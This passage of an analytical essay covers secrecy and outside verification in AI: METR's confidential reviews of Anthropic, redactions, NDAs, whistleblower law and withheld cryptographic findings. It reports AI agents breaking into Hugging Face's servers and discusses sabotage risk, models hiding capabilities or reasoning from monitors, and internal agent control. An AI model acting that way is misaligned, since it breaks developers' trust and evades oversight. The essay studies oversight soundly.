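Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits from the idea that open-weight models are dangerous. Their example also concerns access to a model more than knowledge of how to build it. Anthropic could have published its training methods and still restricted the model, although this would probably have helped Z.ai catch up sooner. A company can also release a model and keep its methods secret, as OpenAI did with o1. The argument for delay therefore does not justify every kind of secrecy. It is weakest for failed experiments, cost figures and records of how a company tested its models, because these would seldom help an attacker.

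It is also unclear how much harm the delay prevented. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argued in October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight from the start, because there was little public sign of disaster more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. A few weeks later, after a wave of serious software flaws had come to light, he largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) but admitted that he was nervous about it. He described a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the site. The lack of a disaster is weak evidence against the delay, because defenders had five months to use Mythos to find software flaws before attackers could download GLM-5.3.

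## Outside reviews under confidentiality terms

A company that does not want to publish its methods can still show them to an outsider who promises to keep them confidential. The outsider studies the evidence and publishes a conclusion, and everyone else has to decide how far to trust it. METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California, has published a series of such reviews since 2025, mostly about Anthropic. It gradually gained access to far more of Anthropic's data, but in its largest review, in November 2026, it could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

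### The pilot review of 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acts on its own against its developer's intentions and so contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. Ten weeks later, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team agreed but thought some of the supporting arguments might be overconfident.

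The team read both the full report and the version with Anthropic's planned cuts. It also had a review by another team inside Anthropic, samples of test data, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. It could question staff in a shared Slack channel and talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide certain capabilities and that Anthropic had told METR about any surprising innovation that would affect what the model could do. METR published the list but could not publish the answers. To check the answers, it got permission to interview employees who had not seen them. By the time it published, it had completed only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR admitted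 that its practices would not be adequate if a developer tried to manipulate the review.

The questions turned up a mistake. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. A model penalised for what it writes there may learn to hide bad reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone with only the public report would probably not have known to ask.

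Under an NDA, Anthropic could review METR's text before publication, but made no changes. METR informally understood that the review was meant to catch leaks, not to approve conclusions. Anthropic made small cuts to its own report and marked where they were. METR thought the cuts struck a reasonable balance, since the missing details would plausibly help competitors.

The only cuts that affected METR's assessment concerned differences between models, including an estimate of how much "effective compute" had grown from one to the next. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power, so people who study the pace of AI research would like to have this estimate. METR received it but could not directly verify it, so METR had to trust the company too.

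An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones, while the published review listed 3 and 9. Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in the meantime, but readers can't see whether METR also dropped objections it should have kept. METR (2026) later dealt with this by publishing two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of the 3 March revision, and describing how the reviews differed.

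### Two reports in May 2026

In May 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, and concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Part of that evidence came from a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

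METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, such as its own later tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field. If METR had published only this conclusion, readers would not have learned that it thought Anthropic's argument had failed.

Readers could follow these objections but could not check all of them. Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey, which it only summarised. It contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that the reviewers had seen some of the non-public evidence through other work with Anthropic, and that they had not considered whether the company was right to leave it out. A report without redactions isn't necessarily more open, because readers can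 see that a sentence has been blacked out but may not know that evidence was never included.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, also from May, examined the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would deliberately cause harm. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and study non-public evidence about how they kept agents under control. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. According to METR's posts, reprinted in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

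That statement is valuable because it lets readers treat the public evidence as most of what mattered. The pilot also had a "silent exit" option, which let a company leave without public notice. This option makes nervous companies more likely to join, but it also makes the overall results harder to interpret. Suppose ten companies joined such an exercise and four got bad results. If three of those four left silently, readers would see one bad result among seven companies instead of four among ten, even though the evaluator reported every remaining result honestly.

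### Closer access from October 2026

A developer's right to veto a review can similarly distort what readers learn, and Anthropic had that right over the review METR published on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the internal version of the company's August 2026 report and called their own work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or cut any part of the text, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and left its conclusions unchanged. Readers therefore got the whole review, but could see only a redacted public version of the report it assessed.

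Jurkovic and colleagues expected future terms to differ because Anthropic had just announced a new arrangement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days earlier, Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, but that Anthropic could still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, cautioned that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

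### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most ambitious review examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work lasted just over 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. It also saw scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the team did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

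Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The public part of the case uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
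|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |

An index like this has no natural unit, which explains much of the spread. Going from 80 to 90 percent on an exam is a bigger advance than going from 50 to 60 if the last questions are much harder than the rest, but a similar one if they aren't. METR therefore had to assume how difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The 95 percent interval does not cover this uncertainty. The problem grows as models approach full marks, because fewer unsolved tasks remain to measure them with. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

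METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

Outsiders can reconstruct only part of the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of newer, unreleased models make that argument much less plausible, but only METR and Anthropic know how those models performed on each test. These qualifications are easily lost. AP (2026) wrote in the summary line of a story that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year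 earlier, and the line did not mention the range or well-specified tasks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, and thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said that some experiments never used to happen because writing the code for an idea took a day or two. The researcher also said that AI now let people test many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

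Both answers suggest that a shortage of skilled labour had been holding the research back, whether that labour has since come from people or machines. Compute may still have mattered, because ruling out training compute doesn't rule out the compute used for experiments, which Tadepalli thinks explains much of the acceleration.

In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR was right to treat this as very loose evidence. Under Greenblatt's formula from the section on economic models, 12 times the labour would make progress almost four times as fast even with no extra compute, which is about double METR's estimate.

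### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment without METR's consent. In return, METR could disclose that the company had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. They did, since Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table of what it had seen but could not discuss. As Bot Mutiny summarises it, the missing evidence included:

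- key intermediate measures of progress
- estimates of how fast algorithms were improving
- details of bottlenecks
- details of forecasts

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. A sceptic who expects a shortage of chips or slow experiments to become the limit can't see whether METR considered the same problem, or what would change METR's mind.

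METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it. Publishing the evidence might therefore not have settled anything, but a second opinion would help most when evidence is ambiguous, and nobody outside the two organisations can provide one.

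Anthropic influenced the review's questions as well as its text. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that part midway through. METR had not reached a conclusion, so the decision is not evidence that the answer was embarrassing. However, the public still lacks a figure that would help it judge how seriously the company takes safety.

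METR took no payment for the assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mainly to analyse data. It also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Even a heavily redacted review can reveal how a company's public wording compares with its private estimates. In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated the claim. METR had access to the private version, whose central estimate, according to Brinsa, was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. From figures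 in the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its estimate, and a company that suspects its estimate is too high has some reason to say "not yet". But a reader could have taken the statement to mean 1.2 as easily as 1.97, and the difference matters for safety policy. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

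METR's central figures, including its main estimate of about two, do not contradict Anthropic's public claim, because the two organizations measured different things. Anthropic compared the pace of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress, whatever the cause. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help, so AI would be making it about 1.7 times as fast. The full effect is probably larger, because AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025.

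### The dispute over publication rights

In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic says it wants evaluators to see information it considers too sensitive to release, such as details of compute and training, and to publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". After the November assessment, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

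This argument is persuasive for some of the material. If METR had described which changes to training saved Anthropic the most compute, competitors could have started copying them immediately. People who worry that AI is advancing too fast should also dislike that outcome, because the report would have sped up AI progress further. The argument is weaker for numbers that show how much something improved but not how. Rivals could not reproduce a gain just from an estimate that algorithms became twice as efficient in some period, although they might conclude from it that a certain kind of research is worth more money.

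Companies also worry that evaluators will leak what they learn. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Such rules reduce the risk of a careless remark or a stolen file, but they don't help when a company objects to what the evaluator wants to publish, which is what most of the disagreement is about.

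The powers over evaluators' reports that Reuters described in October 2026 differ greatly. A right to redact covers specific information, but Anthropic's right to approve some evaluators' reports could also cover their conclusions. METR's November terms were closer to OpenAI's stated practice, because METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could tell readers about the cuts.

A company loses little by letting a reviewer mention the cuts, but doing so helps readers a great deal. Without that permission, METR would have appeared to base the conclusions of its November assessment mainly on the benchmark trend. Some readers would then have dismissed those conclusions because the trend is so uncertain, and others would have assumed they could check everything important themselves.

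A committee of the UK House of Commons took up the same problem in correspondence between 27 November and 4 December 2026. Anthropic conceded that redaction makes verification hard. The correspondence also covered a request for confidential disclosure, which would let more people examine the evidence without giving it to competitors. Members of Parliament would probably need technical advisers to understand the evidence, and the public would still have to trust the reviewers' account, but those reviewers would not need the company's goodwill to do another review. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which, unlike an evaluator's contract, would not require the company's consent.

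### Publishing evidence instead of verdicts

Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued for more openness in September, before the assessment came out. She thinks it is too early for evaluators to verify companies' safety claims, as much of the public discussion assumes they will, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She argues that evaluators should instead work as scientists would, forming hypotheses about the risks, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator was not lying, but they could judge difficult questions of interpretation for themselves.

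She expects companies to be among those that benefit most from publication. Social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to exchange details privately, so they learn about each other's safety work largely from public documents, which rarely give enough detail for them to copy it. Publication would also bring in scientists from outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but gain much less than company employees from moving fast. It would also let people judge the evaluators, because readers who see only a verdict can't tell a careful investigation from a lazy or overly friendly one.

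Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible, because evaluators have limited time and must respect intellectual property. She cites METR's report on a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, for which the team published an appendix on its methods but not its code or prompts. Even so, she thinks a careful reader can interpret the evidence in that report about as well as she can. Readers of her colleagues' November assessment could not interpret its evidence that well.

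The first benefit Cotra describes, that publication helps competitors learn, also worries Anthropic, because they may learn how to build stronger models as well as safer ones. An evaluator can often separate the two, for instance by describing how a company investigates a safety incident without describing how it trains its models. They are largely inseparable when the subject is the speed of research, because the best evidence about why a laboratory is moving faster would also help others do the same. Her proposal therefore works best for evidence about safety practices.

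A verdict can be useful even when little evidence accompanies it. Mowshowitz says that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's findings persuaded many people to expect faster progress. Those people were right to give some weight to a careful team that had seen the private data, but how much weight depends on whether the team had reasons to hold back.

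### Reviewers who want to return

An evaluator that depends on companies for access risks losing it by criticising them. Without lying, or even noticing its own caution, it might choose a milder word, accept a redaction it considers unjustified, or not ask for a document that the company would probably refuse. A company's veto can have the same effect even if the company never uses it, because the evaluator knows about it while writing. METR acknowledged in November that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

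Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors work for the government, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also argues that free use of a company's models is a form of payment, because the company sells access to them.

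The essay is weaker on funding. Gyges suspects that money from investors in Anthropic reached METR through another organisation by design, but admits to having no proof. METR says that donations fund its work and that it discloses any conflicts of interest it can't remove. But the objection about access doesn't depend on where the money comes from, because an evaluator with no financial ties would still need an invitation.

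The published reviews contain some evidence against serious softening. In May METR rejected the argument in Anthropic's risk report, and in November it criticised the effect of the redactions and published the 1.97 figure. But readers see only what METR chose to write and the company allowed it to publish, so they can't tell from these examples how often METR held back. In principle, concern for its reputation should also discourage an evaluator from softening its reviews, because a company gains little from the approval of an evaluator that nobody believes. This works only if outsiders can tell when a review is too soft, which requires the evidence that the companies redact.

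Some remedies are fairly simple. METR's practice of publishing both its original and its updated review makes it harder for objections to disappear during revision. Evaluators would also have much less reason for caution if a contract guaranteed them access for several years, whatever they wrote. Gyges goes further and proposes giving a professional auditor legally enforceable powers. Anthropic is also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. If they examined the same evidence as METR and reached a different conclusion, readers would learn something important, but agreement would be less reassuring than it sounds as long as all three need Anthropic's permission to return.

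## Non-disclosure contracts and classified work

A contract or a government rule can hide the fact that a secret exists, whereas a redaction usually leaves a visible gap. Enough of these hidden secrets have become at least partly public to show what outsiders did not know, for how long, and what changed when they found out.

### The sponsor of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI built it with more than 60 mathematicians and kept the problems unpublished. Its first paper on the benchmark, dated 7 November 2024, did not name a sponsor. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2 percent of the problems, compared with 2 percent for the best earlier model. The same day, Epoch AI released a new version of the paper with a line thanking OpenAI for its support.

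OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark. In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch AI complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the mathematicians who contributed to the benchmark had not known about the funding. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract with OpenAI had prevented earlier disclosure (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the mathematicians had also signed NDAs, but these only required them to keep the problems confidential.

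OpenAI's sponsorship of the FrontierMath benchmark stayed secret for 43 days after the first paper, and the terms of the deal stayed secret for about a month longer. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that the December announcement did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI planned to keep a separate set that OpenAI could not see, but Bruce pointed out in *Bruce's Shortform* that this set did not exist yet. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems.

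Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. When Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10 percent. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have given the model more computing time or better tools, or used an earlier and smaller set of problems, so the lower score is not evidence of cheating. But readers in December 2024 thought the benchmark was independent of OpenAI, when OpenAI had paid for it and could read most of the answers.

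OpenAI may have had an ordinary commercial reason for the secrecy, since competitors would have learned what it was working on from seeing its name on the paper. That doesn't explain why the mathematicians couldn't be told of its involvement in confidence before they agreed to contribute. Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part.

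### What departing staff could not say

Unlike an NDA, a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even criticism based on public facts. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement and keep its existence secret. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, potentially worth millions of dollars.

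OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the threat. Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that carried his signature and gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within about a week of her first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where both sides had agreed not to disparage each other.

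The agreements also made it hard to interpret former employees' silence. Suppose ten safety researchers leave a company and none criticises it. Their silence is mild evidence that they were satisfied if they are free to speak, but almost no evidence if each would lose a large sum of money by speaking. An outsider who doesn't know about the agreement will misread it.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed in July 2024. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. A company has good reason to stop former staff from passing trade secrets to a rival, but an NDA already does that without banning criticism.

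### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 2 October 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* described reports that some of the material might have gone to an outside safety organization. OpenAI gave its public account a week later, saying that the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Chan's Associated Press report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), noted that the company was no more specific than that.

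Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

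These accounts disagree more about motives than events. Korbak could have had permission to talk to METR and still have shared something he was supposed to withhold. OpenAI could have enforced a genuine policy more strictly against people it found troublesome. An outsider would need to read the policies and the messages to judge, and OpenAI has published neither. METR knows what it received but presumably owes OpenAI confidentiality too.

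The researchers also fear that the company's statements about them have discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety. If so, the dismissals could weaken outside reviews, because evaluators such as METR interview employees to check a company's answers. Employees who think a misjudged remark could get them fired will say less, and readers of the review will not know what they left out.

### What whistleblower law protects

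US law overrides some confidentiality agreements. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, forbids contracts that stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements did this. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

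Both rules concern illegal conduct, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal, as thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in an open letter in June 2024. California's SB 53 fills part of this gap for employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, they can report it even if the developer has broken no law. They can also report violations of SB 53.

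The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

SB 53 does not protect reports to journalists or to private evaluators such as METR. It also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is broader in that it can protect people who go public if officials fail to act or the danger is imminent.

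### How classification differs from a contract

Classification is much harder to escape than an NDA:

| | NDA | US classification |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposes it | The parties, by signing | An authorised government official |
| Who can lift it | The party it protects, usually the company | The agency that classified the information, or officials above it |
| Whom it binds | Those who signed | Potentially anyone, though prosecutors have mostly charged people who had authorised access |
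| Penalty | Dismissal or a civil claim for damages | Loss of clearance, or up to ten years in prison for each offence |

OpenAI could release its former employees from contract terms by sending them a letter, but no company can authorize an employee to disclose classified information, even if the company would like the public to know it. Contractors to intelligence agencies, which at one time included the makers of Cyc, may have to follow both non-disclosure contracts and classification rules.

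The US government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A discovery at a private laboratory therefore does not become classified just because it is dangerous. But if the laboratory applies for a patent, the government can impose a secrecy order like those of the Second World War.

### Testing rules that nobody outside can read

The unpublished US framework for releasing advanced AI models began with President Trump's June 2026 executive order, which called for a voluntary system to give the government access to them up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposes no licensing requirement. But Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models. Anthropic restored them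 19 days later.

In July, Whitford (2026) reported in *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* that companies and policy groups were already worried about the government's lack of transparency. She also described an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. In September, prominent organizations from the left and the right wrote a letter asking the government to publish the framework. The records that Protect Democracy obtained revealed only part of it.

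The need to keep test questions private justifies hiding part of the framework, perhaps including the passing scores, but not the rules about who decides, how long the decision may take and whether a company can appeal. If those rules are secret, a small developer can't plan a release, and the public can't tell whether officials held a model back because of its test results or because of a quarrel with its maker.

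Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. This raised fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review the most advanced systems. The article gave no reason for Anthropic's decision. On the same day, the company did promise to give "wide-ranging access" to an outside organization, apparently METR, that had investigated security incidents at OpenAI. But the institute, which had tested an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, could not compare the new one with it.

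### The unexplained seeds

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the internet's traffic, and its security depends partly on the choice of curve. In 2000 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of standard curves, including one called P-256. Each came with a seed, a 20-byte number that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation.

A hash function, a scrambling calculation that nobody knows how to reverse, turned the seed into one of the numbers in the curve's equation. The procedure was supposed to show that nobody had designed the curve, because nobody could choose a curve and work backwards to its seed. But someone could still try one seed after another. If one curve in a billion had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, the agency could have found such a curve after about a billion attempts.

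This suspicion had some basis. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The best available account of the seeds was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made them by hashing a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise. Neither man could remember the exact words, and Solinas died in 2023. Amateurs tried to guess the sentence, and the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda organised a bounty for the answer.

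In October 2026 an AI model took less than half an hour to find that the story was wrong, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). The NSA's program had read the time from the computer's clock, used it to start an ordinary random number generator, and tried each 20 bytes of output as a seed until it got valid curves. P-256 came from a run that started on 16 August 1997. Valsorda confirmed the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) by writing his own version of the program.

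Valsorda also calculated how much room this left for cheating. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, so if the NSA could have picked any of them, and any of the first 16 valid curves that followed, it would have had about a billion options, or 2^30. The main published scenario for a backdoor needed 2^70, about a trillion times as many. About half of the valid seeds never appeared in the standard, and nobody knows why, but the allowance of 16 curves is large enough to cover this.

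Outsiders waited 26 years for an explanation that turned out to be harmless. Robinson (2026), in *A Good Day for Cryptography*, says nobody could remember exactly how the engineers had made the seeds. Valsorda adds that specialists had no serious concerns even before the discovery, but that speculation had damaged confidence in sound systems. The NSA could have prevented both the wait and the damage by publishing a few lines of code in 2000.

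The answer made a deliberate backdoor much less likely, but it could not show that the curves were secure. Less than seven weeks later, Valsorda was urging people to stop relying on P-256.

### A weakness without a name

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the operators of America's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. It said that AI companies had made "recent discoveries" affecting some of the cryptography now in use, but did not say which. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that it had been briefed but that he could not give all the details. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice to assume that the problem affected anything using elliptic curves or RSA, both very common methods.

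The next day Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse refused to name the algorithms and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. His confirmation is stronger evidence than the companies' word alone, because his agency employs its own experts and does not sell AI. But he did not say whether those experts had reproduced the attack or only read about it.

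On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the US government. They said the findings were not an immediate threat and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had found the weaknesses, so outsiders can't work out how long the findings were kept secret before the NSA's warning.

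Outsiders tried to deduce the rest. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), Valsorda noted that the NSA had told operators to look for elliptic curves other than the large P-384 and P-521, but had not told them to look for RSA. He concluded that 256-bit curves such as P-256 were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. In *What do we do with keys?* (2026), Garrett cautioned that an algorithm's absence from the NSA's approved list does not mean it is insecure, because the agency typically recommends only one algorithm of each type. In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (2026), the blogger Andy Wang suspected that the NSA had known of the weakness for over a decade. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new counts against this, although an official who knew otherwise would probably not have been free to say so.

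Even if Valsorda is right about the curves, the size of the problem is unknown. The best public attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^120 would be 256 times as fast but still impractical, while a rich government might be able to carry out one that took 2^80. In *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), int08h admits to having no idea how bad the weakness is. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the resulting speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable.

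The reasons for withholding the details are unusually strong. Companies can often fix a software flaw in days, but replacing cryptography takes years, and Britain's timetable gives even the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. Anyone who learned the method before then might be able to read private messages, including old ones that spies had recorded. Even the algorithm's name would help attackers, who could then set their own AI models to work on it. The Information reported that OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography.

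However, defenders also need to know what to replace first. An organization that can't adopt the new standards immediately has to choose a stopgap. Prince's warning covered RSA, but Valsorda thought RSA might be adequate for now. The secrecy may also have protected less than the government hoped, since Valsorda published his list of likely algorithms on the day of the NSA's warning.

Anthropic had been much more open a few months earlier, in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method not yet in use. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that such an attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code on a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovers the secret keys. It is reasonable to publish an attack when nobody depends on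 the system yet and to withhold it when billions of people do, but as a result outsiders have more difficulty checking the findings that matter most.

### Secrets that never came out

Each of these secrets came out, fully or partly, for a particular reason. The restriction on FrontierMath ended when OpenAI launched o3, and someone gave OpenAI's exit documents to a journalist. The seeds contained enough information for a computer to recover their origin. The NSA could not get people to replace their cryptography without admitting that something was wrong. Researchers would have nothing to study if a contract had no end date and no unhappy signatory, so these cases can't show how common such secrets are.

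They are also a poor guide to how long secrets last. Suppose that companies began keeping 200 secrets five years ago, and that half come out after one year and half after 20. A researcher today would see only the 100 that came out after one year and conclude that secrets last a year, when the true average is more than ten years.

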